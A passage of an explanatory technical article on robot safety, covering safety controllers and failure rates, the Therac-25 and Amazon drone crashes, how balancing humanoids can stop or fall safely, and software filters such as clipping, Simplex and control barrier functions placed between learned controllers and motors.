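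Unlike safe torque off, the other functions in the table depend on a stored speed, range or torque. They protect people only if those parameters are right, so drive makers usually require an engineer to enter and confirm them in a special procedure. The drive may also need the gear ratio and the zero position of the joint, because its sensor often sits on the motor and not on the limb.

A drive that monitors a single joint cannot by itself limit the speed of the hand. Suppose three joints each turn at 0.5 radians per second, and the hand is 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 metres from them. If all three joints move the hand in the same direction, it moves at 0.75 metres per second, even though no single joint contributes more than 0.4. To limit hand speed, the robot needs a computer that receives data from all its joints.

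### From a sensor reading to a power cut

That computer is usually the safety controller. Many have two channels, meaning two processors that perform the same calculation separately and can each stop the robot. As an invented example, suppose the hand must stay below 0.25 metres per second, a speed limit that industrial-robot standards have long used when a person operates the robot by hand. A fault in the main computer then causes the arm to accelerate at 10 metres per second squared. The safety controller responds as follows:

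1. Two sensors on each joint measure its angle, and each channel reads its own set. This takes up to 2 milliseconds.
2. Both processors calculate the speed of the hand from the joint angles and the stored lengths of the arm. They compare results and stop the robot if they disagree by more than a small tolerance. Otherwise, each checks the speed against the limit. This takes 8 milliseconds.
3. When a processor finds that the hand is too fast, it turns off its output to the drives. The drives may run only while both outputs are on, so one working channel is enough to stop the robot, and a broken wire stops it too. The signal takes 5 milliseconds.
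4. The drives apply safe torque off, which takes another 5 milliseconds.

During these 20 milliseconds the arm has continued to accelerate:

0.25 + 10 × 0.02 = 0.45 metres per second

The hand therefore reaches nearly twice the permitted speed, with more than three times the energy, before the motors lose power. To keep the true speed below 0.25 metres per second, the designer would have to set the threshold at 0.05, which would make the robot almost useless. Limiting torque as well is a better remedy, since a weaker push produces less acceleration in the same time.

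Cutting power does not stop the arm at once, either. On many robot arms, a magnet holds the brakes open and springs close them when the current stops, which can take tens of milliseconds. If the arm is moving downwards and the brakes need 50 milliseconds to grip, gravity can add 0.5 metres per second to its speed.

Faster electronics help, but they can't limit the force at the very start of a collision. Škerlj and Haddadin (2026), in *Sub-Millisecond Reflexes for Continuous Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, built control software for a Franka arm that checks its limits a thousand times a second and changes its behaviour within 0.1 milliseconds. They drove the arm into a rigid surface thirty times at speeds of 0.09 to 0.26 metres per second, with a force threshold of 15 newtons. The peak force was still well above the threshold, and the arm took 0.12 seconds on average to relieve the pressure.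 They explain that no feedback control can reduce the force in the first 10 to 20 milliseconds of an impact, which depends on the arm's mass and speed.

In another test, Škerlj and Haddadin steered each joint past a position limit that they had set 0.2 radians, or about 11 degrees, before the arm's built-in limit. The joints overshot by 0.08 radians on average, which would carry a hand half a metre from the joint 4 centimetres too far. None reached the built-in limit, so the margin was large enough at the speeds they tried. Their limits are stored in text files that users can edit without recompiling the program. This is convenient in a laboratory, but a typing error can remove the margin.

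A complete stop can cause harm. When the brakes lock, an arm that has trapped someone against a table may keep pressing. Škerlj and Haddadin prefer to have the motors carry only the arm's own weight so that the person can push it away, but this requires working power, sensors and software. An ordinary safety controller cuts the power because an arm can stay still without any of these, but a legged robot falls over without power.

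### What performance level d covers

Safety controllers can fail too. ISO 13849-1, an international standard for machine control systems, grades safety functions by the probability of a dangerous failure, which is one that leaves the function unable to act when needed. The grades, called performance levels, run from a, the lowest, to e. At level d, which is common for the safety functions of industrial robots, the probability is between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶ per hour.

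A single channel that fails dangerously on average once in 30 years of continuous use has a dangerous failure rate of about 4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is too high for level d. Two such channels can reach level d if they test each other often enough to detect a failure in one before the other fails.

For one robot that runs 4,000 hours a year, level d means one dangerous failure in 250 to 2,500 years. A fleet of 10,000 such robots runs 40 million hours a year:

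40,000,000 × 10⁻⁷ = 4 failures a year

40,000,000 × 10⁻⁶ = 40 failures a year

Each of these failures disables a safety function, but it can injure someone only if the robot also exceeds the limit while the function is disabled. But the calculation covers only one function per robot, so the fleet will have more failures in total if separate circuits monitor speed, position and the emergency stop.

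These figures describe random hardware failures. ISO 13849-1 also requires measures against systematic failures, such as software reviews and tests, but it gives no probability that an engineer will enter a wrong number. If the maker sends its whole fleet of 10,000 robots a speed limit of 2.5 metres per second instead of 0.25, both channels of every robot load the same wrong value. The robots can then move ten times as fast as intended, although the calculated failure rate of their hardware has not changed.

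### The Therac-25

The best-known case of software replacing a physical safeguard is the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited. Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave six patients massive overdoses, and at least three of them died as a result. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner reconstructed the accidents in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993).

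The Therac-25 treated some patients with a weak electron beam. For others, it fired a beam about a hundred times as strong at a metal target to produce X-rays. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path. The older Therac-20 had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks that kept the beam off if this equipment was in the wrong position. The manufacturer, AECL, did not carry all of them over to the Therac-25 and relied more heavily on software.

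In Tyler, Texas, in 1986, an operator selected X-rays by mistake and changed the entry to electrons within about eight seconds, while the machine was still setting its magnets. Part of the software did not register the change, and the strong beam fired without the target in place. A different error caused the overdose in Yakima, Washington, in January 1987. The software added one to a counter each time it ran a certain routine, and skipped a position check whenever the counter was zero. The counter was stored in one byte, which holds values only up to 255, so it returned to zero on every 256th pass.

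Leveson and Turner found that the Therac-20 had one of the same software errors. When students at a Chicago hospital entered treatments in an unusual order, the machine blew fuses, but nobody received an overdose because its hardware interlocks blocked the beam. Few accidents offer such a direct comparison of the same fault with and without a physical safeguard.

In its 1983 safety analysis, AECL estimated the probability that the computer would select the wrong mode at 4 × 10⁻⁹, but it excluded programming errors. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, AECL suspected a faulty switch, changed the design and claimed that the machine was at least five orders of magnitude safer. The overdoses continued because the switch had probably not been the cause.

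### The Amazon drone crashes of December 2024

Two Amazon MK30 delivery drones crashed at a test range in Pendleton, Oregon, on 16 December 2024 when they came back to land. Nobody was hurt. According to *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (Claims Journal, 2025, reprinted from Bloomberg), one drone cut the power to its six propellers at a height of 66 metres, and the other did the same four minutes later at 56 metres. Without air resistance, an object that falls 66 metres lands at about 130 kilometres per hour.

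The US accident investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), gave the probable cause of one of the crashes as "an improper altitude indication from a recent software update", which led to the loss of power, according to RecallCheck's copy of the official record, *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*. The wrong altitude came from lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The software registered a landing, so it switched off the propellers, which is the safest response on the ground but makes a drone fall if it is still in the air.

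The sources blame the update for the lidar failure but disagree about whether rain contributed. Claims Journal describes light rain that morning and cites NTSB documents stating that the update had made the sensors more susceptible to rain. DroneDJ (2025) also attributes the false readings to rain and a change that made the lidar more sensitive. But FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* cites the NTSB's final report as saying there was no rain in the area that day. Two drones failing in the same way within four minutes also points to a systematic failure, since two unrelated components are unlikely to have broken so close together.

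The previous model, the MK27, had a physical check on landing. Two metal prongs under the drone, called squat switches, moved inwards when it touched the ground. One of three people who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg said that the MK27 confirmed a landing only if at least two of its three sensors, the lidar and the two switches, detected one. If that description is right, a lidar error alone would not have stopped the propellers in the air, because both switches would still have been out.

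Amazon removed the switches from the MK30 and has not explained why. One possible reason is that the MK30 drops its packages from about 4 metres up, whereas Amazon designed the MK27 to be able to land in customers' gardens. Amazon called Bloomberg's report misleading and said it was irresponsible to assume that the older system would have prevented the crashes. Squat switches can also fail. If mud jammed both inwards, they would outvote a working lidar. But they seem well suited to guarding against the Pendleton failure, because a software update cannot push in a metal prong. Two extra lidars with the same update might have given the same wrong altitude.

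The US Federal Aviation Administration approved Amazon's changes to the altitude system in March 2025. Amazon told Bloomberg that the drone now combines several sensor inputs, so one wrong lidar reading can no longer cause an accident. Amazon declined to describe how the system works, so outsiders cannot judge whether a single faulty update could still corrupt all the inputs at once.

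## Stopping a robot that has to balance

Amazon's drones fell because their software switched off the motors in mid-air. A two-legged robot can also fall if its motors switch off, because it stays upright only while they keep correcting its balance. Michele Silva of the safety engineering firm Reynolds & Moore told the Wall Street Journal, in the article Mint carried, that a humanoid that loses power "can fall over and crush you".

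### The energy of a fall

The energy of a fall depends on the robot's mass and on how far its centre of mass drops:

energy = mass × 9.81 × (height when standing − height when lying)

Some humanoids now weigh nearly 200 pounds, or about 90 kilograms. Suppose the centre of mass of such a robot is 0.95 metres above the floor when it stands and 0.15 metres when it lies flat. The fall then releases

90 × 9.81 × 0.80 = 706 joules

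In the ISO/TS 15066 model, a chest that receives the permitted impact force of 280 newtons absorbs about 1.6 joules. The fall releases about 450 times as much energy. A person underneath would not absorb all of it, but even a tenth would far exceed 1.6 joules. Agility Robotics' Digit 5 is heavier still, at 129 kilograms and 1.81 metres tall, according to techAU's *Agility Robotics lifts the cage*. Falling the same distance, it would release about 1,000 joules.

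People near a falling robot have little time to get out of the way. If a stiff robot 1.75 metres tall is leaning by 5 degrees when its power fails, it hits the floor about 1.25 seconds later. If its knees buckle instead, it can hit the floor in about half a second.

### Three kinds of stop

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories.

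| Category | What the machine does | Arm bolted to the floor | Robot that has to balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cuts power to the motors at once | Coasts until its brakes grip | Falls |
| 1 | Brakes under power, then cuts the power | Stops smoothly, and its brakes hold it | Stays up only if it first reaches a posture that needs no power |
| 2 | Brakes under power and keeps the power on | Holds its position | Keeps balancing while its motors, sensors, software and battery work |

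An emergency stop has to be category 0 or 1, so the power must eventually go off. Brakes that lock the legs would help only a little. If the centre of mass is 12 centimetres behind the front edge of the feet, a steady push of about 80 newtons at chest height tips a rigid 90-kilogram robot over. A robot therefore needs to sit, kneel or lie down before it loses power.

Getting there takes more than slowing the motors. In the simplest model of walking, which treats the robot as a single mass on a weightless leg, a robot comes to rest only if it puts its foot the right distance ahead of its centre of mass:

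distance = speed × √(height of the centre of mass / 9.81)

At 1 metre per second and a height of 0.95 metres, the distance is 31 centimetres, so the robot has to take another step. That step requires working leg motors, a tilt sensor and software that places the foot.

The stop therefore depends on the software it is meant to override. If that software has caused the dangerous movement, it may also fail to bring the robot down safely. A safety controller can give the main computer a fixed time, say two seconds, to reach a stable posture, and cut the power if it does not. A faulty robot can then thrash for up to two seconds before it falls. A shorter limit would make working robots fall more often, because some would lose power before they could reach a stable posture. The Unitree H1 that thrashed on its crane in May 2025 was easier to stop safely, because the crane would have held it up without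 power.

The safety controller could also run its own small balance program, used only for kneeling. Engineers could test such a program more thoroughly than a large learned controller. But it would have to take over mid-step, perhaps while the robot is carrying a box, and it would still depend on the same legs.

Those legs can fail too. Suppose a robot has twelve leg joints, each of which breaks down on average once in 30 years of continuous use, and any one breakdown makes it fall. The robot would fall about once every 22,000 hours of use. A hundred such robots working 4,000 hours a year would have about 18 falls a year, even with perfect software. Designers can use two processors that check each other, but they can't easily add a backup for a knee joint.

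### Agility's robot that kneels

Agility Robotics, an Oregon company, makes Digit, a robot that moves bins in factories and warehouses. According to the company's *Built for the Real World*, the third generation of Digit had only a remote emergency stop. The company then added a safety controller outside the robot to reduce the risk, but this created a new risk, because Digit would fall if it lost communication with the controller.

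Agility next put a safety controller on board and added a category 1 stop, which also operates when Digit loses communication. According to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*, the motors stay powered until the robot can stop without falling over. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* reports that the onboard controller meets performance level d. That grade covers the controller's safety functions. Staying upright also depends on the legs and the balance software, so the grade does not mean that Digit will fall less than once in a million hours. Agility has not explained which computer balances the robot during the stop.

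Agility did not consider these measures enough to protect people nearby, and kept every Digit it deployed behind barriers. Melonee Wise, then its chief product officer, said at a trade show in May 2025 that there were "zero 'cooperatively safe' humanoid robots" (Tech Briefs, 2025). She meant robots that can safely share a space with a person when the two are not handling the same object.

On 15 September 2026, Agility unveiled Digit 5, which it says meets that description. It uses AI and sensors to detect people, and it can move away, stop or sit down. According to techAU, a separate safety controller triggers these responses if somebody comes too close. Digit 5 also signals with lights and sounds before it moves. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a promotional video in which Digit drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner.

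If kneeling lowers the centre of mass of a 129-kilogram robot from 0.95 to 0.5 metres, a later fall releases about 440 joules instead of 1,000, and the robot reaches less far across the floor. A robot in a stable kneeling position can also lose power without falling.

The robot may not be able to kneel before someone reaches it. If kneeling takes two seconds (an invented figure), a person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 3.2 metres in that time. Someone who steps round a corner two metres away would reach the robot while it was still moving. Sensors mounted on walls could give an earlier warning, and Fort Robotics, a Philadelphia company, sells controllers that combine such data. But the robot would then depend on a radio link again, and would have to kneel whenever the link failed.

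A load makes kneeling harder. Digit 5 can lift 22.7 kilograms, and holding that load 40 centimetres in front of the robot's centre of mass shifts the combined centre of mass forward by about 6 centimetres, half the margin in the locked-legs example. The balance software has to measure the load or read it from a parameter.

The public evidence for Digit 5 is Agility's own statements and video. NVIDIA, which supplies the computer that detects people, runs a lab that inspects the safety of robots' AI systems. A US accreditation body has approved the lab, but NVIDIA's announcement describes the lab's work as a foundation for companies on their "path to certification", and NVIDIA has a commercial interest in the result. An earlier Digit passed a field safety inspection recognised by OSHA, according to *Meet your robotic coworker*, a blog post by the vendor Gend. That inspection came before Digit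 5, so it can't show whether Digit 5's kneeling works.

Customers will also have to wait to test it. eWeek's *Digit v5 Humanoid Robot Targets 20-Hour Workdays With Rapid Charging* reported in August 2026 that the first units would reach customers in December. techAU now puts early access in the first half of 2027 and general sale at the end of that year.

### Falling in a controlled way

Neura Robotics, a German company, has a different plan for its 80-kilogram humanoid, 4NE1. Its founder, David Reger, told the Wall Street Journal that if a knee joint stops responding, the robot first tries to recover its balance and, if it can't, collapses onto itself like an imploding building. This would keep it from landing on someone two metres away, but not on a child at its feet. The resisting joints or the floor would still have to absorb most of the energy. The newspaper cites only Reger for this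 behaviour and mentions no test.

Synapticon, a German maker of motor drives, has explained in more detail how such a collapse could work. When a drive detects a fault, it connects the motor's windings to each other, as Synapticon describes in an account of its white paper. A turning motor with permanent magnets generates a voltage. In short-circuited windings, this voltage drives a current that resists the turning. At low speeds, the braking torque at the joint is roughly

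torque = N² × k² × joint speed / R

where N is the gear ratio, k is the motor's torque per ampere and R is the resistance of the windings. With a k of 0.1 newton metres per ampere, an R of 0.1 ohms and a 30:1 gear, a knee that carries 90 newton metres sinks at 1 radian per second and takes about 1.6 seconds to bend by 90 degrees. With a 10:1 gear, the brake is only a ninth as strong and barely slows the fall. The low gearing that softens collisions therefore makes this kind of braking less effective.

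The method is attractive because it needs no balance software. However, the formula gives no torque when the joint is still, so the brake can slow a fall but cannot hold the robot up. Synapticon's white paper *Advanced Functional Safety for Humanoid Robots* claims that the damping keeps the robot upright, but the company's award submission, *ACTILINK-JD featuring POSITRON Safety AI*, describes a gradual collapse away from people. Keeping the robot upright would require active motor control. Steering the collapse would require stiffening some joints more than others and knowing where people are, so it would again depend on sensors and software.

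The submission also calls this "the world's first certified Safe Guided Falling". Synapticon's *POSITRON SAFETY AI* says more specifically that the testing company TÜV Rheinland certified the controller hardware. Such a certificate is independent evidence that the electronics are reliable, but it does not show where a particular robot will land. Synapticon's *Humanoid Robot Safety* describes an installation for an unnamed robot maker but gives no results from fall tests. Synapticon is also a partner in a research project at the German university RPTU, which lists a certification procedure for humanoids among the things the project still has to develop.

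### Adding the fall to the separation distance

Synapticon proposes adding a fall zone, S_f, to the formula for the distance people must keep from a moving robot. The *POSITRON Whitepaper*, Synapticon's notice for the Automate trade show, describes S_f as the area a falling humanoid sweeps. The award submission gives it as "height × velocity". This can't be the complete formula, because height times speed is not a distance.

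A simple calculation still shows why the term matters. The arm in the earlier example moved at 1 metre per second and needed a protective distance of 1.07 metres. Suppose a 1.75-metre humanoid walks at the same speed and topples stiffly towards the person after the same reaction time of 0.1 seconds. The fall takes 1.25 seconds, so the person can walk 2.16 metres before it ends. The robot covers 0.10 metres before it starts to fall and 1.75 metres as it falls. With the same allowances of 0.18 metres for intrusion and measurement errors, the distance is

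2.16 + 0.10 + 1.75 + 0.18 = 4.19 metres

Nearly half of this is the distance the person walks while the robot falls. A fall zone equal to the robot's height would leave out that distance unless the designer also used the fall time in place of the braking time.

The full fall zone, a circle with a radius of 4.19 metres, covers 55 square metres. In Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026), Agility's Daniel Diez complains that a warehouse cannot put every robot in a 10-by-20-foot plexiglass enclosure, which covers about 19 square metres. Keeping people out of the fall zone would take up about three times as much floor, but only while the robot was moving nearby. To let people come closer, a maker has to show that falls are rare enough to disregard, or that the robot will kneel or collapse within a smaller area.

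### Fences and wheels

A fence avoids most of these problems because it protects people even if the balance software fails completely. The fence must be strong enough to stop a falling robot, and the robot needs a safe way to stop when someone opens the gate. Agility's fenced robots have the longest operating record among the approaches described here. Claims Journal reports that the company works in nine customer facilities and has logged more than 65,000 hours, but gives no number of falls.

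Those hours are too few to prove that a robot doesn't need the fence. If no dangerous failure occurs in n hours, we can say with 95 per cent confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3/n per hour. For 65,000 hours, that is 4.6 × 10⁻⁵, about 46 times the upper bound for performance level d. Showing that the rate is below that bound would take about three million hours without a dangerous failure.

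Other makers leave out the legs. Dexmate, a company in the San Francisco Bay Area, puts the battery and electronics of its robots in a wheeled base. "It will not fall," its co-founder Yuzhe Qin told the Wall Street Journal. This is also a maker's claim, but it is much easier to check than a claim about balance software. If the centre of mass is 0.4 metres high and 0.3 metres inside the nearest wheel, the robot must tilt by 37 degrees before it tips, compared with 7 degrees for the humanoid with locked legs. A customer can confirm this angle on a ramp with the power off. A heavy load on a long arm reduces the margin, and the robot cannot climb stairs. In a building with flat floors, though, wheels seem the better choice.

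### ISO 25785-1

The existing standards leave a gap for balancing robots in factories. According to Fraunhofer IPA (2025), a German research institute, ISO 10218 does not cover humanoids, and ISO 13482, the standard for service robots, covers them only outside industry. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies and found that most focused on physical safety, including falls, and fewer on standards.

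ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill the gap. It will cover industrial mobile robots, with legs or wheels, that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. Part 1 deals with the robot, and a later Part 2 will deal with installing it for a particular job. ISS's *ISO/WD 25785-1*, a catalogue entry from Serbia's standards institute, listed the text as a working draft in June 2025. A year later, ISO listed it as a committee draft at stage 30.20, meaning the committee's national members were commenting on it. They still have to vote on a public draft. The German institute DIN opened a project in March 2026 to adopt the standard in Europe.

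The Wall Street Journal reported in July 2026 that the standard is expected in mid-2028, about half a year after Digit 5 is due to go on general sale. Early buyers will therefore have to judge the robot's stopping behaviour without a finished standard. Robot makers are helping to write it. Tech Briefs names Kevin Reese of Agility as project leader and Federico Vicentini of Boston Dynamics as another leader of the US delegation. Few other people have as much experience with falling robots, but their employers will have to meet the requirements they help write.

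The draft applies only to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so it would not have covered the robot that kicked a girl at the science museum in Xiangyang. It also leaves out household robots and robots whose speed and direction are controlled only by an operator.

Airborne robots are also outside its scope, although a drone with several propellers has a worse version of the same problem. It can stop safely only by hovering or landing, which takes working motors, sensors and software, and it can hover only until the battery runs down. One of Amazon's drones fell 66 metres. Without air resistance, each kilogram that falls that far hits the ground with about 650 joules, nearly as much as the whole 90-kilogram humanoid in the example above. A parachute works without the propellers, but something has to release it in time. At Pendleton, the software had registered a landing, so a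 parachute that relied on the same altitude reading would probably not have opened.

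## Software limits between a learned controller and the motors

Software between the learned controller and the motors can change a dangerous command before any joint moves, whereas kneeling or collapsing limits the harm after something has gone wrong. A software limit is easier than a steel stop to adapt to a room or a task, but one wrong number can disable it.

### Why engineers check the command and not the network

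A designer can easily bound a network's outputs by ending the network with a function whose values always lie between −1 and 1, then scaling those values to the joint's range. But "keep the hand 30 centimetres from any person" limits what happens in the room, so whether an output obeys it depends on what the camera shows. Nobody can test every possible image, because the number of possible colour images of just 224 by 224 pixels has more than 362,000 digits. Mathematicians can prove some properties of small networks, but to prove this one they would need an exact description of which images contain a person. Engineers train networks to recognise people because nobody can write such a description.

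The ISO/IEC technical report TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), adds that a network's behaviour comes more from data than from a specification. If the training data leave out an important case, the model will be wrong there. Further training also makes earlier tests less reliable, because it changes the behaviour that engineers tested. A team that had spent three million hours showing that a robot's dangerous failures are rare enough for performance level d might have to start again after an update.

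Training gives a network only a tendency, sometimes a weak one, to stay within a limit. Morton, Mohnot and Pavone (2026), in *Constrained Whole-Body Tracking for Humanoid Robots*, tested two published networks that make a humanoid copy a person's movements. Developers of such networks often penalise collisions between the robot's own limbs during training. Yet when the simulated robot copied somebody crossing their arms, its arms collided in about 38 per cent of frames with either network. Engineers therefore treat a network's output as a proposed command and check it with ordinary code that is short enough to review.

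### Clipping

The simplest check replaces any value outside a range with the nearest value inside it:

clipped command = min(max(command, lower limit), upper limit)

With clipping, if a joint's range is −1 to 1 radian per second and the network outputs 4, the motor receives 1. Clipping needs no model of the robot or the room. It works for almost any output, but the programmer has to handle "not a number", a special value that a failed calculation can produce. Checking whether that value is above the limit returns false, so careless code lets it through.

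Clipping can also change the direction of a movement. Suppose the network outputs commands of 2 radians per second for one joint and 1 for another, and the limit for each is 1. Clipping reduces the first command to 1 and leaves the second unchanged, so the hand moves in a different direction. Scaling both commands by half, to 1 and 0.5, slows the hand but keeps its direction. On a robot that has to balance, either method may weaken a movement that would have prevented a fall.

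A fixed range also does not change with the robot's surroundings. To protect a hand that might be lying on a table, a clip has to keep the robot within 0.15 metres per second, the limit for a trapped hand, everywhere it moves.

### Switching to a simpler controller

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute developed the Simplex design in the 1990s. It pairs a complicated controller with a simple one that engineers can verify. A monitor switches to the simple controller when the machine gets close to a state from which that controller could no longer return it to safe operation.

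Suppose an arm moves towards a person at 1 metre per second, the monitor takes 0.1 seconds to react, and the simple controller brakes at 2 metres per second squared. The arm then travels

1 × 0.1 + 1² / (2 × 2) = 0.35 metres

before it stops. The monitor must therefore switch while the arm is still at least 0.35 metres from the boundary, or earlier if the network could speed the arm up during that tenth of a second.

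With Simplex, a developer can retrain the network without repeating the proof, because the proof covers only the monitor and the simple controller. However, switching to the simple controller interrupts the task, and that controller has to work from every state in which it might take over. Braking is usually enough for an arm, but a humanoid in mid-step would need something like a small program that makes it kneel, which is much harder to verify.

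*SafeFlow* (2026) describes a related switch on a Unitree G1 that turns written prompts into movements. When someone entered "double backflip" mid-sequence, a gate rejected the planned motion before it reached the tracking controller. The robot returned to standing, then carried on with later prompts. Unlike a Simplex monitor, which checks the robot itself, this gate checks the plan in advance, so it may not help if a harmless plan goes wrong during execution.

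### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function allows a gentler correction. It is a number, h, that engineers calculate from the robot's state. They define it so that h is zero or positive in every safe state and negative in every unsafe one. The filter permits a command only if

dh/dt ≥ −αh

where dh/dt is the rate at which h would change under that command, and α is a positive number that the engineer chooses. When h is large, it may fall quickly. As h shrinks, so does the permitted rate of fall, and at zero h may not fall at all. In the fastest approach that the condition permits, h decays exponentially:

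h(t) = h(0) × e^(−αt)

This approaches zero but never reaches it, so a robot that starts in a safe state and always obeys the condition stays safe.

Many commands usually meet the condition, and the filter picks the one nearest to the network's:

safe command = the u that minimises |u − u_network|², subject to dh/dt ≥ −αh

The filter leaves the network's command unchanged if it meets the condition. Suppose h is a hand's distance from a wall. Then dh/dt is minus the hand's speed towards the wall, so the condition limits that speed to α times the distance. If α is 1 per second and the hand is 20 centimetres from the wall, the limit is 0.2 metres per second. If the network commands 0.6 metres per second towards the wall and 0.4 along it, the filter reduces the speed towards the wall to 0.2 and leaves the speed along it at 0.4, so the hand can continue its task.

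Each further obstacle adds another condition of the same kind. Computers solve such problems quickly, and Morton and colleagues handled more than 300 conditions over a thousand times a second on a desktop computer. They also found that "nearest" needs a careful definition on a humanoid, because a small change in a leg command can trip the robot. Their motor torque filter prioritizes preserving the forces under the feet, then the movement of the hands and feet, then posture.

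Sometimes no command meets every condition, for example when people approach a robot from both sides. Liu, Hou and colleagues chose to hold the arm still in that case in *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* (2026). They filtered the arm commands that a human operator sent to a G1 through a virtual-reality headset, and kept the robot's tool at least 5 centimetres from neighbouring switches. If the operator kept pushing towards the wrong switch, the arm returned to its starting posture and waited for a new authorisation. The operator reported success in ten of twelve rounds on the real robot, and the robot never operated the wrong switch, but with so few rounds the true rate of wrong operations could still be as high as 22 per cent. Morton and colleagues instead let their filter relax the conditions slightly, so it always produces a command but gives only what they call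 a "soft" guarantee.

### A braking value that is ten times too high

A condition on distance alone assumes that the motors can deliver whatever speed the filter asks for. With an α of 10 per second, a hand 10 centimetres from a wall may approach it at 1 metre per second, but it must then slow down at 10 metres per second squared. If the motors can't do that, the hand hits the wall. Engineers can allow for this by including the stopping distance in h:

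h = d − d_min − v²/(2a)

Here d is the distance to the obstacle, d_min the smallest distance allowed, v the speed towards the obstacle and a the deceleration that the robot can achieve. Suppose d is 1.3 metres, d_min is 0.3 metres and a is 2 metres per second squared. Then h is not negative as long as the speed is at most

v = √(2 × 2 × 1.0) = 2 metres per second

from which the robot stops in exactly 1 metre.

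The filter enforces this through the acceleration. For an obstacle that stands still, the barrier condition becomes

acceleration ≤ a × (αh/v − 1)

At 1 metre per second and the same distance, h is 0.75 metres. With an α of 2 per second, the robot may accelerate at up to 1 metre per second squared, so if the network outputs 3, the filter reduces it to 1. When h reaches zero, the formula gives −a, which is full braking.

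Now suppose somebody enters 20 for a instead of 2. The same filter permits

v = √(2 × 20 × 1.0) = 6.3 metres per second

The real machine still brakes at 2 metres per second squared and needs 10 metres to stop. If it starts braking at 1.3 metres, it hits the obstacle about 0.2 seconds later at 5.9 metres per second. Until the braking began, the calculated h was never negative, so the robot would have looked safe to an engineer watching that value, and a code review would have found nothing wrong. The proof is still valid, but only for the model, which brakes ten times as hard as the real machine.

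A separate speed cap of 2 metres per second in the motor drives would reduce the damage but would not prevent the collision. With the wrong value of a, the filter might not command full braking until the robot was 0.1 metres from the boundary, and the robot would hit the obstacle at about 1.5 metres per second.

Smaller errors are normal. In *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots via Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2026), the computer model of the humanoid TOCABI had a mass of 96 kilograms, but the real robot weighed 102. With the same braking force, such an error would add about 6 centimetres to the 1-metre stop, well within the 0.3-metre margin. The paper's filter allows for such errors. *SHIELD* (2025) uses a rougher model, which treats a walking G1 as a point that moves at the commanded speed. A plain barrier function on that model would cause collisions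 or make the robot extremely cautious. SHIELD therefore learns how the real robot departs from the model, but it guarantees safety only in expectation, which is weaker than a guarantee for every run.

A wrong parameter can also make the filter's output wrong. The G1 takes target angles, so Morton and colleagues' filter calculates a safe torque and converts it into a target angle by dividing by the stiffness k_p. The drive multiplies by its own k_p to get the torque back. If the filter's k_p were 100 and the drive's were 1,000, a joint at rest would receive ten times the torque the filter had calculated.

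### Experiments with vision-language-action models and humanoids

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a learned controller that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. In *VLSA*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) added a barrier filter to π0.5, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence, and believe they were the first to combine the two. A second AI model identifies the object most likely to be in the way. Ordinary code then fits an ellipsoid around that object, and the filter keeps this ellipsoid and a second one around the gripper apart.

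Hu and colleagues tested the filter on a simulated Franka arm that moved bowls, cups and other household objects in 32 cluttered scenes, with 50 attempts at each. The share of attempts without a collision rose from 17.1 to 68.9 per cent. Task success rose from 57.8 to 67.5 per cent, because the arm knocked fewer objects into its own way. But on the longest tasks, success fell from 54.3 to 46.3 per cent. They note that the filter can push the arm into positions that are rare in the VLA's training data, such as unusually high ones, from which it may not be able to resume the task.

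Their theorem states that the gripper will never hit the obstacle, provided that the second AI model has named the right object and the ellipsoid fully encloses it. With the filter, 31 per cent of the attempts still included a collision. Hu and colleagues attribute most of these collisions to failures in naming or enclosing the object. The filter also left the rest of the arm unprotected.

In *VLPSA*, Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) protected the whole arm and anything it holds. Their software builds a three-dimensional map from depth sensors and solves Poisson's equation on it to get a barrier function h, which is zero on every visible surface and positive in the space between. The filter applies the barrier condition at hundreds of points on the arm and the held object. In 1,600 attempts on the same set of tasks, the share without a collision rose from 23.1 to 91.2 per cent.

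The extra protection reduced the number of tasks completed. Wilkinson and colleagues reran the older filter under their own rules, giving it the correct obstacle each time. It avoided collisions in 73.0 per cent of attempts and completed 68.1 per cent of the tasks, whereas the new filter completed 55.5 per cent. The two were about equal in tasks completed without a collision, at 54.4 and 52.1 per cent. In tasks that varied the object to pick up, the new filter cut success from 49.5 to 39.0 per cent. Sometimes the VLA went off course and reached for an object that the filter would not let it touch.

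On the humanoid, Morton and colleagues compared a filter before the network, which corrected the movement the network had to copy, with one after it, which corrected the torques that resulted from its output. In the arm-crossing test with one of the two networks, the first filter alone reduced the frames with a collision from 37.6 to 8.5 per cent. Some collisions remained because the network did not follow the corrected movement exactly. The torque filter alone reduced them to 0.35 per cent, and both filters together to 0.02 per cent. In a second test, the robot made a karate chop above a table that its hand was not allowed to touch. The table below gives the results for both filters together.

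| Test (simulated) | Measure of violation | Without filter | With filter | Task success, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues, 1,600 attempts | Attempts with a collision | 82.9% | 31.1% | 57.8% → 67.5% |
| Wilkinson and colleagues, 1,600 attempts | Attempts with a collision | 76.9% | 8.8% | 49.1% → 55.5% |
| Morton and colleagues, crossing arms, 100 trials | Frames in violation | 37.6% | 0.02% | Not reported |
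| Morton and colleagues, karate chop, 100 trials | Frames in violation | 20.6% | 0.05% | Not reported |

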